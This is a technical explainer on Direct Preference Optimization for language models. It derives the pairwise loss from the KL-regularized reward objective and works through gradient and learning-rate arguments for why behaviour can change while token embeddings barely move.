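# Direct Preference Optimization: how a pairwise loss changes behaviour with little visible change in token embeddings

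## What DPO trains and why its effect seems puzzling

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains a language model on pairs of responses to the same prompt, where a person, or a model standing in for one, has marked one response as better. Training raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the other. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced the method in *Direct Preference Optimization* as a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which developers had used to train the first popular chat assistants. DPO is now a routine stage of development. *WildTrace* (2026) lists it as one of the three usual ingredients of post-training, the work developers do on a model after its initial training on raw text. *What Broke & Why* (2026) places preference tuning, whether by RLHF or DPO, in the middle of the standard sequence.

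DPO can greatly change a model's behaviour, yet some researchers report that its token embeddings look almost the same afterwards. How surprising this is depends on what token embeddings do in the model.

### From a prompt to a probability

A tokenizer splits a prompt such as "Is the bank open on Sunday?" into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each one a number. The number identifies a row in a table. That row is the token embedding, a list of values (4,096 of them in Meta's Llama-2-7B) that is the same wherever the token occurs. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (Xiao and Zhu, 2026) describes the standard design, in which the model adds a vector marking the token's position to the token embedding and passes the sum into a stack of layers. Llama-2-7B has 32 layers.

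In each layer, attention mixes in information from earlier positions, and a small feed-forward network then transforms the result at each position separately. The output vector at a given layer and position is called a hidden state. A mask blocks information from later positions, so the hidden state at "bank" can draw on "Is the" but not on anything after "bank". The hidden state at the question mark can draw on the whole prompt.

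That last position supplies the first token of the response. For every token $t$ in the vocabulary the model stores a second vector, the unembedding vector $u_t$. Multiplying it with the final hidden state $h$ gives the token's score, or logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

$$z_t = h\cdot u_t, \qquad P(t \mid \text{text so far}) = \frac{e^{z_t}}{\sum_s e^{z_s}}$$

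The denominator is the same for all tokens, so it cancels when one compares two candidates, say "No" and "Yes":

$$\log P(\text{No}) - \log P(\text{Yes}) = h\cdot(u_{\text{No}} - u_{\text{Yes}})$$

Training can therefore make "No" more likely by changing the hidden state or the unembedding vectors. The software picks a token, appends it to the text, and repeats the process. The probability of a whole response is the product of its tokens' probabilities.

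A model may use the same table for input and output. GPT-2 and Google's Gemma models do, whereas Llama 3, OLMo 2 and 3 and DeepSeek-V3 store two separate tables, according to Lopardo, Harish and colleagues (2026) in *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space*. Alibaba's Qwen3 family shares the table in models of up to 4 billion parameters and uses separate tables from 8 billion upwards. This matters for any claim that "the embeddings" did not change, because changing an unembedding vector in a shared table also changes the token embedding, while with separate tables the output side could change and leave the input side fixed.

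### The three-step route and what DPO removes

A model trained only on raw text continues whatever text it receives, so it may follow a question with another question. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) changes this by training the model to reproduce good responses to a collection of prompts, token by token. Xiao and Zhu explain that the model also processes the prompt, but only errors on the response tokens are used to update the weights.

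The usual alternative to DPO follows SFT with two more steps, training a reward model and then reinforcement learning. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) presents this sequence as typical of modern training. Developers first sample pairs of responses from the SFT model and ask people which response in each pair they prefer. They use these comparisons to train an explicit reward model, often a copy of the SFT model with an extra layer that outputs a single number, to score the preferred response higher. During reinforcement learning, the language model, now called the policy, generates responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm such as proximal policy optimization (PPO) adjusts the policy's weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. A penalty keeps the policy close to the SFT model, partly because the reward model is accurate only on text similar to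 its training data, and partly because the policy might otherwise produce only a few high-scoring answers.

DPO uses no explicit reward model and generates no responses during training. It also omits PPO's critic, a further network that estimates how much reward to expect (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025, *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*). DPO needs only a fixed set of labelled pairs, the policy, and the reference model, which is a frozen copy of the model from before DPO. The fixed set is one reason some developers still use reinforcement learning with a reward model. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open training recipe, does this to score responses the policy itself currently produces.

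DPO worked well in the original experiments. Rafailov and colleagues trained models to summarize Reddit posts and asked people to compare the results with summaries from a PPO-trained model. Raters preferred the DPO summary to the PPO one 58% of the time, and the SFT summary to the PPO one 43% of the time. Training the SFT model further to imitate only the preferred summaries did not significantly improve it, which suggests that the contrast with the dispreferred summaries mattered.

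### The loss

The quantity that DPO training minimizes is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\log\rho(y_w) - \beta\log\rho(y_l)\big)\Big], \qquad \rho(y) = \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,/\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ the preferred ("winning") response and $y_l$ the dispreferred ("losing") one. The policy $\pi_\theta$ has adjustable weights $\theta$, while the weights of the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ never change. The ratio $\rho(y)$ is the current probability of a response $y$ divided by its probability before DPO began. The logarithm of that ratio, times the constant $\beta$, is the response's implicit reward, and the difference between the two implicit rewards is the margin $m$. The sigmoid function, $\sigma(m) = 1/(1+e^{-m})$, maps the margin to a number between 0 and 1, which can be read as the probability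 of the human choice under the implicit rewards. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ denotes the average over the dataset $\mathcal{D}$, and the minus sign means that lowering the loss raises the likelihood. Rafailov and colleagues derived the formula from the objective of the reinforcement-learning step by a change of variables, so it includes that objective's penalty on drift.

Suppose the reference model gives the preferred response a log-probability of −20 and the dispreferred one −18, so it favours the worse answer. After some training, the policy gives them −18 and −21. The log-ratios are then +2 and −3, and with $\beta = 0.1$ the margin is 0.5. The sigmoid of the margin is 0.62, so the loss on this pair is 0.47, down from 0.69 at the start, when the policy and reference model were identical. With $\beta = 1$, the same shift would give a margin of 5 and a loss below 0.01.

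The margin also affects how strongly a pair keeps changing the policy. Each gradient step raises the log-probability of $y_w$ and lowers that of $y_l$, scaled by $\beta$ and by a weight of $\sigma(-\text{margin})$. The weight is 0.5 when the margin is zero, 0.38 in the example with $\beta = 0.1$, and under 0.01 with $\beta = 1$. A smaller $\beta$ therefore lets the policy move further from the reference model before the weight becomes small. Rafailov and colleagues found that without this weight, the language model could degenerate.

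The DPO loss depends only on the probabilities of whole responses and has no term for embeddings, hidden states or layers. Many different changes to the weights could lower it equally well.

### The puzzle and its three readings

In *D-STEER*, Raina, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025) call DPO's success conceptually puzzling. They ask how a loss of the form $\log \pi(x, y_w) - \log \pi(x, y_l)$ can strongly change behaviour "without visibly reshaping semantic representations or token embeddings".

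The formula in their question is shorthand. It omits the reference model, $\beta$ and the sigmoid, which appear in the full loss in their introduction, and it would need a minus sign to be minimized. The reference model's probabilities are constant during training, so on any single pair the full loss and the sign-corrected shorthand push the weights in the same direction. *Tradeoffs Between Alignment and Helpfulness in Language Models with Steering Methods* (2024) had already used the same reduced loss to liken one training step to steering, which adds a fixed vector to the hidden states. But the two losses differ in how strongly they push. Under the shorthand, the push never weakens, however far the policy has moved, and every pair counts equally, whereas the full loss concentrates on pairs that the implicit rewards still rank wrongly. Part of the apparent mismatch between a simple loss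 and a powerful effect therefore comes from the abbreviation.

"Without visibly reshaping" could mean that the embedding tables don't change, that the hidden states keep their structure, or that the weights change very little. Each possibility requires a different measurement.

The claim that the embedding tables barely change is the easiest to check and the least informative. Raina and colleagues froze the token embeddings while training Llama-2-7B, so the tables' stability in that experiment resulted from the set-up and is not evidence about DPO. Freezing the tables also leaves most of a large model's parameters trainable. In the 2.8-billion-parameter version of Pythia, an open research model, Lopardo and colleagues count about 9.2% of the parameters in the input and output tables combined.

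More importantly, the embedding table does not store what a word means in a given sentence. *Quasi-Orthogonality and Polysemy* (2025) describes a token vector as "a starting point, not a complete meaning". "Bank" near "loan" and "bank" near "river" start from the same row and end up with different hidden states. Liu and Han (2026), in *ICA Lens*, observed this in GPT-2 Small, a 12-layer model. They wrote a paragraph with four uses of "bank", two financial and two about a river's edge, and split the vector at each occurrence into components that a person could inspect and label. All four were identical at the embedding, with "Bank, Mortgage" among the strongest components, but they differed in the layers that followed. After "sitting on the grassy", the components at "bank" included ones for water and, in later layers, for crouching and sitting. After "Maya stopped at the", they included finance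 and investment.

In the fourth occurrence, "bank" is followed by "of earth holding the river in place", so a human reader takes it as a river bank. The model's components at that token were still partly financial because the layers compute the meaning at each position from the preceding text alone, and that text had just mentioned a bank with counters and vaults. Because the layers compute this meaning, a model could come to treat a word quite differently in context while the word's row in the embedding table stayed exactly the same.

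Raina and colleagues make a stronger claim about hidden states, writing that the model's "internal semantic topology remains largely intact" after DPO, which means roughly that concepts keep their places relative to one another. Much depends on how this is measured. A common measure is cosine distance, which registers the angle between two vectors and ignores their length. Scott, Pat and Liesaputra (2026), in *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs*, applied it to words with two senses in GPT-2 Small, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-32B. In GPT-2 Small, the average distance between the two hidden states of the same word fell from 0.215 in the middle layers to 0.167 in the late ones, while the next-token predictions read from those states grew further apart, from 10.7 to 16.5 on a standard measure of divergence.

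Scott and colleagues then used activation patching, which copies internal values from one run of a model into another to see what they cause. When they moved a late hidden state from one sentence into the other, about 95% of the ten most likely next tokens carried over in all three models. Their sentences are an imperfect test of word meaning, because in some of them ("The bank of the river was muddy") the words that settle the meaning come after the ambiguous word and so cannot affect its hidden state. The mismatch between angle and output does not depend on this flaw. The study did not involve DPO, but it gives a reason for caution about any before-and-after comparison, because hidden states with only a small angle between them may still lead to very different text.

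*Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compares the weights of published models before and after each training stage. In the Tulu 3 models, which build on Llama 3.1, DPO left 81.4% of the weights unchanged at 8 billion parameters and 95.2% at 70 billion, counting differences of up to 0.00001 as unchanged. SFT left only 6% to 15% unchanged in the models examined. By this measure DPO changes little, but 18.6% of 8 billion is still about 1.5 billion weights, and the number of altered weights alone does not determine how much the hidden states change.

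Researchers have offered four partly overlapping explanations. The first is that embeddings are the wrong place to look, because they supply only context-free inputs and DPO acts on the layers that process them. Second, Raina and colleagues argue that DPO shifts hidden states in roughly the same direction for every prompt and leaves the arrangement of concepts alone. Third, measurements by Mukherjee and colleagues suggest that DPO makes many small changes across the network. It altered weights in nearly every matrix of the 8-billion-parameter Tulu model, and the changes to a matrix spanned on average 99.8% of the independent directions available to them. The fourth explanation is that DPO selects behaviour the model already had available. *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence* (2026) supports this with evidence from the open model OLMo-2-32B, where an internal direction for valence (roughly,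 good versus bad) barely changed after pretraining, while the model's tendency to choose in accordance with it rose markedly during DPO.

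## How the pairwise loss contains a reward and a limit on drift

All four explanations have to be consistent with the DPO loss. Rafailov and colleagues derived this loss from an older objective that rewards good responses and penalizes moving away from the reference model. The DPO loss keeps the reward intact, but it fully keeps the penalty only under conditions that real preference data rarely meet.

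### From a reward to the best policy

In the reinforcement-learning step of RLHF, developers look for the policy $\pi$ that maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}),\qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

The function $r(x,y)$ scores a response $y$ to a prompt $x$. The second term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average log-ratio of the policy's probability to the reference model's over responses sampled from the policy. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities and positive otherwise. The constant $\beta$ sets the strength of this penalty. At $\beta=0.1$, each unit of average log-ratio lowers the objective as much as losing a tenth of a unit of reward.

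This problem has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta},\qquad Z(x)=\sum_{y}\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The best policy $\pi^*$ gives each response its probability under the reference model, multiplied by $\exp(r/\beta)$ and divided by $Z(x)$ so that the probabilities sum to one. We can prove this by taking the logarithm of $\pi^*$, solving for $r$, and substituting the result into the objective, which for one prompt becomes $\beta\log Z(x)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$. The first term does not depend on $\pi$, and the divergence is never negative and is zero only when $\pi=\pi^*$, so the objective is highest there.

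Tutunov, Grosnit and Bou-Ammar (2025), in *Many of Your DPOs are Secretly One*, get a solution of the same form by using a Lagrange multiplier to enforce the constraint that probabilities sum to one. Their $\beta$ is the inverse of the usual one. In the usual convention, their solution requires $r-\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ to be equal for all responses. If one response had a higher reward than another after subtracting the penalty for drift, moving some probability to it would raise the objective.

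Suppose a question has only two possible answers, and the reference model gives the better one a probability of 20%. If the better answer's reward is 0.5 higher than the other's, the optimal policy gives it 97% at $\beta=0.1$ but only 29% at $\beta=1$. As $\beta$ approaches zero, all the probability goes to the highest-reward response. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) calls this limit preference collapse because the resulting policy reflects no minority preferences.

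The solution relies on two assumptions. The first is that the reference model gives every response a nonzero probability, since no reward can raise a probability of zero. Language models satisfy this because a softmax never outputs exactly zero, although *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* warns that the rewards DPO infers are poorly calibrated where the reference probability is tiny. The second is that the policy can be any probability distribution, which is false for a network with a fixed number of weights.

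### From the policy back to the reward

Nobody can compute $\pi^*$ this way for a language model, because $Z(x)$ sums over every possible response. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens there are about $10^{450}$ responses of 100 tokens. Rafailov and colleagues therefore ran the formula backwards and expressed the reward through the policy. If $\rho^*(y)$ is the optimal policy's probability of a response divided by the reference model's, the result is

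$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\rho^*(y)+\beta\log Z(x)$$

The uncomputable term is still there. It disappears once the reward enters a model of how people compare responses. The Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952, gives the probability that a person prefers $y_w$ to $y_l$ as $\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)$. Both responses answer the same prompt, so both rewards contain the same $\beta\log Z(x)$, and the subtraction removes it:

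$$P(y_w\succ y_l\mid x)=\sigma\big(\beta\log\rho^*(y_w)-\beta\log\rho^*(y_l)\big)$$

The DPO loss comes from replacing the unknown $\pi^*$ with the trainable policy $\pi_\theta$ and choosing the weights that make the recorded human choices most likely. The implicit reward is therefore the one for which the current policy would already be optimal. Training fits this reward to the comparisons, which also changes the policy because the same weights define both.

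The implicit reward omits the cancelled term, so it equals the original reward minus a quantity that varies from prompt to prompt. It can therefore rank two answers to the same prompt but cannot compare answers to different prompts. This limitation does not affect the choice of policy. Rafailov and colleagues prove that rewards differing only by a prompt-dependent amount produce the same preferences and the same optimal policy, and that each such family contains exactly one reward of the form $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$.

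Bradley–Terry is a strong assumption because it requires one reward function behind all the choices and a sigmoid linking reward differences to the chance of being chosen. *Semiparametric Preference Optimization* (2025) shows that one can learn a policy without fixing the sigmoid if the network can represent the optimal policy. When the network cannot, *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) shows that DPO looks for the reward, among those the network can express, that best reproduces the preference probabilities, giving more weight to comparisons that occur often in the data. According to *Semiparametric Preference Optimization*, such a reward may fit the preferences well and still yield a worse policy. So the derivation shows that DPO and the older objective share an optimum in an ideal case, but not whether DPO matches reinforcement learning in practice.

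### What β limits

In the worked pair from the previous section, the log-ratios of +2 and −3 differ by 5, and multiplying by $\beta=0.1$ gives a margin of 0.5. The weight on the pair's gradient, 0.378, is the steepness of the loss at that margin. It equals the probability that the implicit rewards assign to the wrong choice, so the weight shrinks as the model learns the pair.

At $\beta=0.1$ it decreases slowly. The last column below shows how much training has changed the odds of the preferred response against the dispreferred one by that point.

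| Gap between log-ratios | Margin | Loss | Weight | Change in the odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | −1 | 1.313 | 0.731 | divided by 22,000 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.693 | 0.500 | none |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.474 | 0.378 | multiplied by 148 |
| 20 | 2 | 0.127 | 0.119 | multiplied by 490 million |
| 50 | 5 | 0.007 | 0.007 | multiplied by 5 × 10²¹ |

With $\beta=1$, the weight would already fall to 0.119 at a gap of 2, where the odds have changed by a factor of only 7. Rafailov and colleagues used 0.1 by default and 0.5 for summarization. $\beta$ also multiplies the whole gradient, but setting it to 0.1 mostly doesn't slow training tenfold, because RMSprop, the optimizer they used, divides each parameter's update by the recent size of that parameter's gradients, which largely cancels a constant factor.

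Whether training stops widening the margin depends on the labels. Suppose many people judged the same pair and 62% chose $y_w$. The slope of the average loss is then $\sigma(m)-0.62$, which reaches zero at a margin of about 0.5. Training settles there, as it would under the original objective. A margin of 0.5 multiplies the odds between the two responses by about 148 at $\beta=0.1$ and by about 1.65 at $\beta=1$, so in this setting $\beta$ does determine how far the policy moves for a given strength of preference.

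Preference datasets, however, often record only one judgment per pair, and the loss on such a pair keeps falling as the margin grows. *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (2024), following an argument by Azar and colleagues, shows that if everyone prefers one response, Bradley–Terry implies an infinite reward gap, and the optimal policy gives the other response zero probability at any finite $\beta$. The value of $\beta$ affects how fast training approaches this end point, but not where it is. *Future Policy Approximation for Offline Reinforcement Learning in LLM Reasoning* (2025) raises the same problem for mathematics, where the preference is certain because one solution is right and the other wrong. In practice, developers stop training long before the margin becomes infinite, and similar pairs with opposite labels can act on the shared weights much as a divided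 vote on one pair would, but neither of these limits comes from the KL term.

The objective and the loss also cover different probabilities. The KL penalty averages over everything the policy might write, while the loss for each pair depends only on the difference between the two responses' log-ratios. Log-ratios of +2 and −3 give a margin of 0.5, and so do −10 and −15, although in the second case both responses have become far less likely than they were. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) states that DPO constrains the ratio between the two responses but not how far each one moves from the reference model. The same holds for IPO, a variant meant to prevent overfitting to one-sided preferences. A preferred response can therefore lose probability while its margin grows, which *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) calls likelihood displacement.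 Liu and colleagues describe the KL constraint as implicit in the reference model, which is accurate for the ideal optimum but overstates the constraint when training on a finite set of pairs.

### Why small changes are enough

DPO's effect looks mysterious mostly because of exponentiation: the factor of 148 in the worked pair is $e^5$, a gap of only 5 in log-probability. A response's log-probability is a sum over its tokens, so small changes per token can add up to that gap. If one response of 100 tokens accounts for the whole shift, the average change is 0.05 in log-probability per token, a relative change of about 5% in each token's probability. If two responses of that length share the shift equally, the average is 0.025 per token.

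In the worked pair, the log-probability of the preferred response rose from −20 to −18, while that of the dispreferred response fell from −18 to −21. If these log-probabilities are spread evenly over 100 tokens, the probability of a typical token rose from 81.9% to 83.5% in the preferred response and fell from 83.5% to 81.1% in the dispreferred one. Someone who inspected the model's predictions one position at a time would see almost no change, yet the odds went from about 7 to 1 against the preferred response to about 20 to 1 in its favour.

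The same margin can also come from one token. Suppose the two responses differ only in their final word, and only those two words are possible there. The reference model gives the better word a probability of 12% and the policy gives it 95%, which is again a shift of 5 in the log-odds. The loss is the same whether the change is spread across many tokens or concentrated in one. A small average change per token is therefore compatible with either case, and only a position-by-position comparison can distinguish them.

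Hidden states need not move far either. The log-odds between two tokens equal $h\cdot(u_{\text{No}}-u_{\text{Yes}})$. As an invented example, suppose the final hidden state has a length of 50 and the two unembedding vectors are 1 apart. Shifting $h$ by 0.05 along the line joining them changes the log-odds by 0.05 and, if the shift is at right angles to $h$, turns the hidden state by less than a tenth of a degree. The concentrated change, from 12% to 95%, needs a shift of 5, which turns it by about 6 degrees, a cosine distance of 0.005. By comparison, Scott and colleagues measured an average cosine distance of 0.167 between late hidden states of one word used in two senses. In any model whose hidden states are long compared with the distance between competing unembedding vectors, the preferred next token can change while a measure of overall similarity barely changes.

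The factor of 148 applies to two responses that the model would almost never write word for word. Before training, the preferred response had a probability of about one in 485 million ($e^{-20}$) and the dispreferred one about one in 66 million ($e^{-18}$). Changing the odds between them does not by itself alter the model's behaviour. Behaviour changes when the same small shifts also apply to the many similar responses that the model does write. The loss does not guarantee that they will. That effect has to come from the network, which uses the same weights for all of these responses.

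### What happens at one position

The gradient shows which shifts the training signal favours. At one position, the log-probability of the token $y$ that actually occurs in the response is $h\cdot u_y-\log\sum_s e^{h\cdot u_s}$, where $h$ is the final hidden state after the model's last normalization step. Differentiating gives

$$\frac{\partial\log P(y)}{\partial h}=u_y-\sum_v P(v)\,u_v,\qquad \frac{\partial\log P(y)}{\partial u_v}=\big(\mathbb{1}[v=y]-P(v)\big)\,h$$

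The symbol $\mathbb{1}[v=y]$ is 1 for the token that occurs and 0 for all others. The gradient for the hidden state therefore points from the probability-weighted average of all unembedding vectors towards the vector of the token that occurs. That token's unembedding vector moves towards the hidden state, and every other token's vector moves away from the hidden state in proportion to that token's probability. DPO multiplies these steps by $\beta\sigma(-m)$ for both responses and reverses their direction for the dispreferred one. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) derives the equivalent expression for the logits.

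A model with a vocabulary of three tokens might give 70% to "Yes", 20% to "No" and 10% to "Maybe". If the preferred response continues with "No", the loss pushes the logits in the proportions +0.8 for "No", −0.7 for "Yes" and −0.1 for "Maybe". The multiplier in the worked pair is $0.1\times0.378=0.038$, so the push on "No" is 0.03 before the optimizer rescales it. If the model had already given "No" 99%, the proportion would have been 0.01, so positions where the right token is nearly certain add almost nothing to the gradient.

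In dispreferred responses, the downward push on a token is proportional to $1-P(y)$, so it grows as the token becomes less likely. Only a fall in the weight shared by the whole pair weakens this push, whereas the upward push on a preferred token also fades once the model predicts that token reliably.

The simplest pair consists of two one-token responses to the same prompt. Both share the same hidden state, so the weighted averages cancel and the gradient with respect to $h$ is proportional to $u_w-u_l$, the difference between the two tokens' unembedding vectors. *MetaSteer* (2026) uses this identity to present DPO as a form of steering, but adds that it alone does not give one direction for all prompts, since the competing tokens differ from pair to pair. *Understanding the Learning Dynamics of Alignment with Human Feedback* (2024) derives that the two tokens' unembedding vectors receive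 exactly opposite updates. Such a pair does not update any other unembedding vector.

An optimizer cannot update $h$ directly, because the model recomputes it for every text. Training instead uses the chain rule to compute gradients for the layer weights that produced $h$. How much the unembedding table changes relative to the layers therefore depends on the architecture, the optimizer and which weights the developers have frozen.

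### Adding up a whole response

For longer responses, the contributions add up over all positions:

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}=-\beta\,\sigma(-m)\left[\sum_{t}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_{w,t}\mid x,y_{w,<t})-\sum_{t}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_{l,t}\mid x,y_{l,<t})\right]$$

Here $y_{w,<t}$ stands for the tokens of the preferred response before position $t$. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) stresses that these are sums, whereas ordinary language-model training usually averages, so a 300-token response contributes three times as many terms as a 100-token one.

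Suppose the preferred answer is "The bank is closed on Sunday" and the dispreferred one is "The bank is open on Sunday". *TAB-PO* (2026) points out that the terms for "The bank is" cancel exactly, because these words follow identical text in both answers. If the model gave one of them a low probability, DPO does not directly raise it. The model predicts the fourth word from the same hidden state in both answers, so the gradient there is the one-token case, with "closed" against "open". The words "on Sunday" are also in both answers, but the text before them differs. DPO raises their probability after "closed" and lowers it after "open", although they are correct in both places.

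*Future Policy Approximation for Offline Reinforcement Learning in LLM Reasoning* argues that this kind of side effect damages mathematical training, where a wrong solution may share most of its tokens with a correct one. In *Bridging and Modeling Correlations in Pair-wise Data for Direct Preference Optimization*, Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2024) object more broadly that DPO adds up token rewards as if each token mattered equally. In their method, another language model rewrites only the faulty parts of the losing response, and training then gives extra weight to the tokens that differ.

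The objection is right about the loss but only partly right about the gradient. *Masking Frequent Tokens Sharpens Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) points out that $\beta$ scales every token alike, but tokens can produce very different gradients in the network. In their own measurements, Jiang and colleagues found that within a faulty stretch of a losing response, the model gives the first token a low probability and the following ones much higher probabilities, because those fit the error that has already begun. Since the gradient on a token's logit is proportional to $1-P(y)$, plain DPO already pushes harder on the token that starts the error than on those that continue it.

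### Reading the logits as values

The derivation so far treats a response as a single choice among all possible texts, while the model makes a choice at every token. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, derive the same loss token by token. They treat the text so far as a state $s$ and the next token as an action $a$, which leads to the longer text $s'$. Let $V^*(s)$ be the value of a state: the total reward, net of the drift penalty, that the optimal policy can expect from there on. They then obtain

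$$\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)}=r(s,a)+V^*(s')-V^*(s)$$

The implicit reward of a token is its immediate reward plus the change it makes to the value of the response so far, which measures how well the response is expected to go from there. In the sum over a whole response, each intermediate value is added once and subtracted once, so the only value left is that of the prompt. This value is the same for both responses, so it cancels between them as $\beta\log Z(x)$ did before, and the loss is unchanged.

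In reinforcement learning, $Q^*(s,a)$ is the total future reward after taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting optimally from then on. The optimal policy is a softmax over these values divided by $\beta$, and a language model turns logits into probabilities in the same way. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues conclude that a language model's logits always form the optimal $Q$-function for some reward. If a rater rewards only the complete answer to a yes-or-no question, the opening word "No" can still receive a large implicit reward because it makes a correct answer much more likely. The words after it may receive almost none. Under this interpretation, DPO could concentrate most of a behavioural change in a few decisive tokens, even though people label only whole responses.

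The paper's evidence that this happens is suggestive but limited. After DPO training on Reddit summaries, the researchers wrote two summaries of a post about a job offer, one accurate and one with a false salary ("250k") and a false job title ("management position"). They coloured each token by its implicit reward in a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model. The false details stood out, while the other tokens had similar values in both summaries. Two further examples showed the same pattern. Three posts are too few to measure how often DPO assigns credit to the right tokens, and the researchers call for a larger study.

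If log-probabilities under the trained policy already include future reward, as the theory implies, then searching for a more probable response should find a better one. Another experiment tested this with beam search, which keeps several partial texts at each step and extends the most probable. With five beams, the summaries' win rate against the dataset's preferred summaries rose by 10–15% on 256 test posts, with GPT-4 as judge. With more beams, the summaries became much longer and the win rate fell. A PPO-trained model also improved with two beams and declined beyond that, so the gain can't be attributed specifically to DPO or its implicit rewards.

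The theorem by itself is no evidence that DPO has found the reward people had in mind, because every language model, even one with random weights, has logits that are optimal for some reward. With a finite set of pairs, many ways of dividing credit among tokens fit the labels equally well. *Selective Preference Optimization via Token-Level Reward Function Estimation* (2024) uses DPO to estimate which tokens matter, but it has to assume that the reward of a response is a linear combination of token rewards. The correspondence also does not provide a ready-made training method. *ShiQ*, a later attempt to train language models through their $Q$-values, reports that applying standard $Q$-learning updates directly to the logits is ineffective. Because the theory is stated entirely in terms of logits, two networks with the same outputs have the same $Q$-values, regardless of which weights training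 has changed.

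## The view that embeddings are the wrong place to look

DPO can change a model's behaviour while barely changing its token embeddings. The simplest explanation is that rows of the input embedding table receive only part of the training signal, a low learning rate keeps every weight near its starting value, and a small change has more effect in the model's layers than in the input table.

### Which rows receive a signal

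Both tables are matrices, and the gradient has the same form for every matrix in the network. Ruscio and Thompson (2026), in *The Geometry of Learning*, write it as a sum over token positions:

$$\nabla_W\mathcal{L}=\sum_t \delta_t\,a_t^{\top}$$

Here $a_t$ is the matrix's input vector at position $t$, and $\delta_t$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the output vector. Each weight connects one entry of the input to one entry of the output. If the input entry is zero at some position, that position contributes nothing to the weight's gradient.

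In the layers, almost all input entries are non-zero, so nearly every token in a training pair affects nearly every weight. But looking up a token in the input embedding table amounts to multiplying the table by a vector with a 1 at the token's number and 0 everywhere else, so a row receives a gradient only where its token occurs. Llama 3.1 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, and many of them rarely or never appear in an English preference dataset, so their rows rarely or never receive a gradient.

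Every row of the output table, by contrast, receives some gradient at every position, though most of it goes to the token that occurs and its likely alternatives. In a model that uses the same table for input and output, this gradient also reaches the embeddings of tokens that never appear in the data.

Pairing responses removes part of the signal. In the earlier example, where the bank is "closed" in one answer and "open" in the other, the terms for predicting "The bank is" cancel. *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment* (2024) derives the same result for a simplified model in which training adjusts the logits directly.

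The input row for "bank" still receives a gradient, because the word also influences the predictions that follow it. *AlphaToken* (2026) traces how the gradient of the DPO loss on each token flows back through the hidden states at all earlier positions. The row for "bank" therefore moves in a direction that raises the odds of "closed" relative to "open". The contributions from predicting "on Sunday" only partly cancel. Prompt tokens receive a gradient in the same way, although DPO never trains the model to predict them.

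However, a weak but steady gradient can move a weight almost as far as a strong one under the optimizers most developers use, Adam and AdamW. Like RMSprop, these divide each weight's step by the recent size of its gradients. The exception is a gradient so weak that a small constant in the divisor, $10^{-8}$ by default, dominates. If a token occurs only once, late in training, Adam's momentum keeps its row moving for many steps afterwards, by up to about 30 times the learning rate in total. The gradients therefore explain why the rows of absent tokens do not move, apart from any weight decay, but not why the rows of common words would barely move.

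### How far a weight can move

The learning rate explains that. Mukherjee and colleagues ran DPO on the 8-billion-parameter Tulu 3 model with a peak learning rate of $5\times10^{-7}$. The rate rose over the first tenth of the steps and then fell linearly, with 128 pairs per step. Over 2,000 steps, which would cover 256,000 pairs, a weight that moved by the full learning rate at every step, always in the same direction, would travel

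$$\tfrac{1}{2}\times 2000\times 5\times10^{-7}=5\times10^{-4}$$

The warm-up does not change this total. The settings come from their own run, not the one that produced the published Tulu checkpoints, but the peak learning rate is ordinary for DPO. Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) used the same value for a 1-billion-parameter model in *Similar Models Learn Differently*.

The 0.0005 figure is a practical limit, not a strict one. Adam's steps are usually about the size of the learning rate, but they can reach ten times that, according to *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (Miahi and Belilovsky, 2026). If every step were that large, the limit would be 0.005, but only gradients that kept growing steeply could sustain such steps. In practice, gradients change sign from batch to batch and many steps cancel, so most weights move much less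 than 0.0005.

Miahi and Belilovsky's comparison of weight sizes with rounding thresholds implies that most weights in a language model are larger than about 0.008. Moving a weight of that size by 0.0005 would change it by 6%. Lopardo and colleagues give a rough scale for token embeddings. Early in the pretraining of OLMo-1B, most rows of the input table had a length between 0.8 and 1.0. Spread over 2,048 values, that is about 0.02 per value, so 0.0005 would be a change of 2.5%. Even if every value in a row moved that far, the row would turn by no more than about 1.6 degrees, and its cosine similarity to the original would stay above 0.999, which is practically no change.

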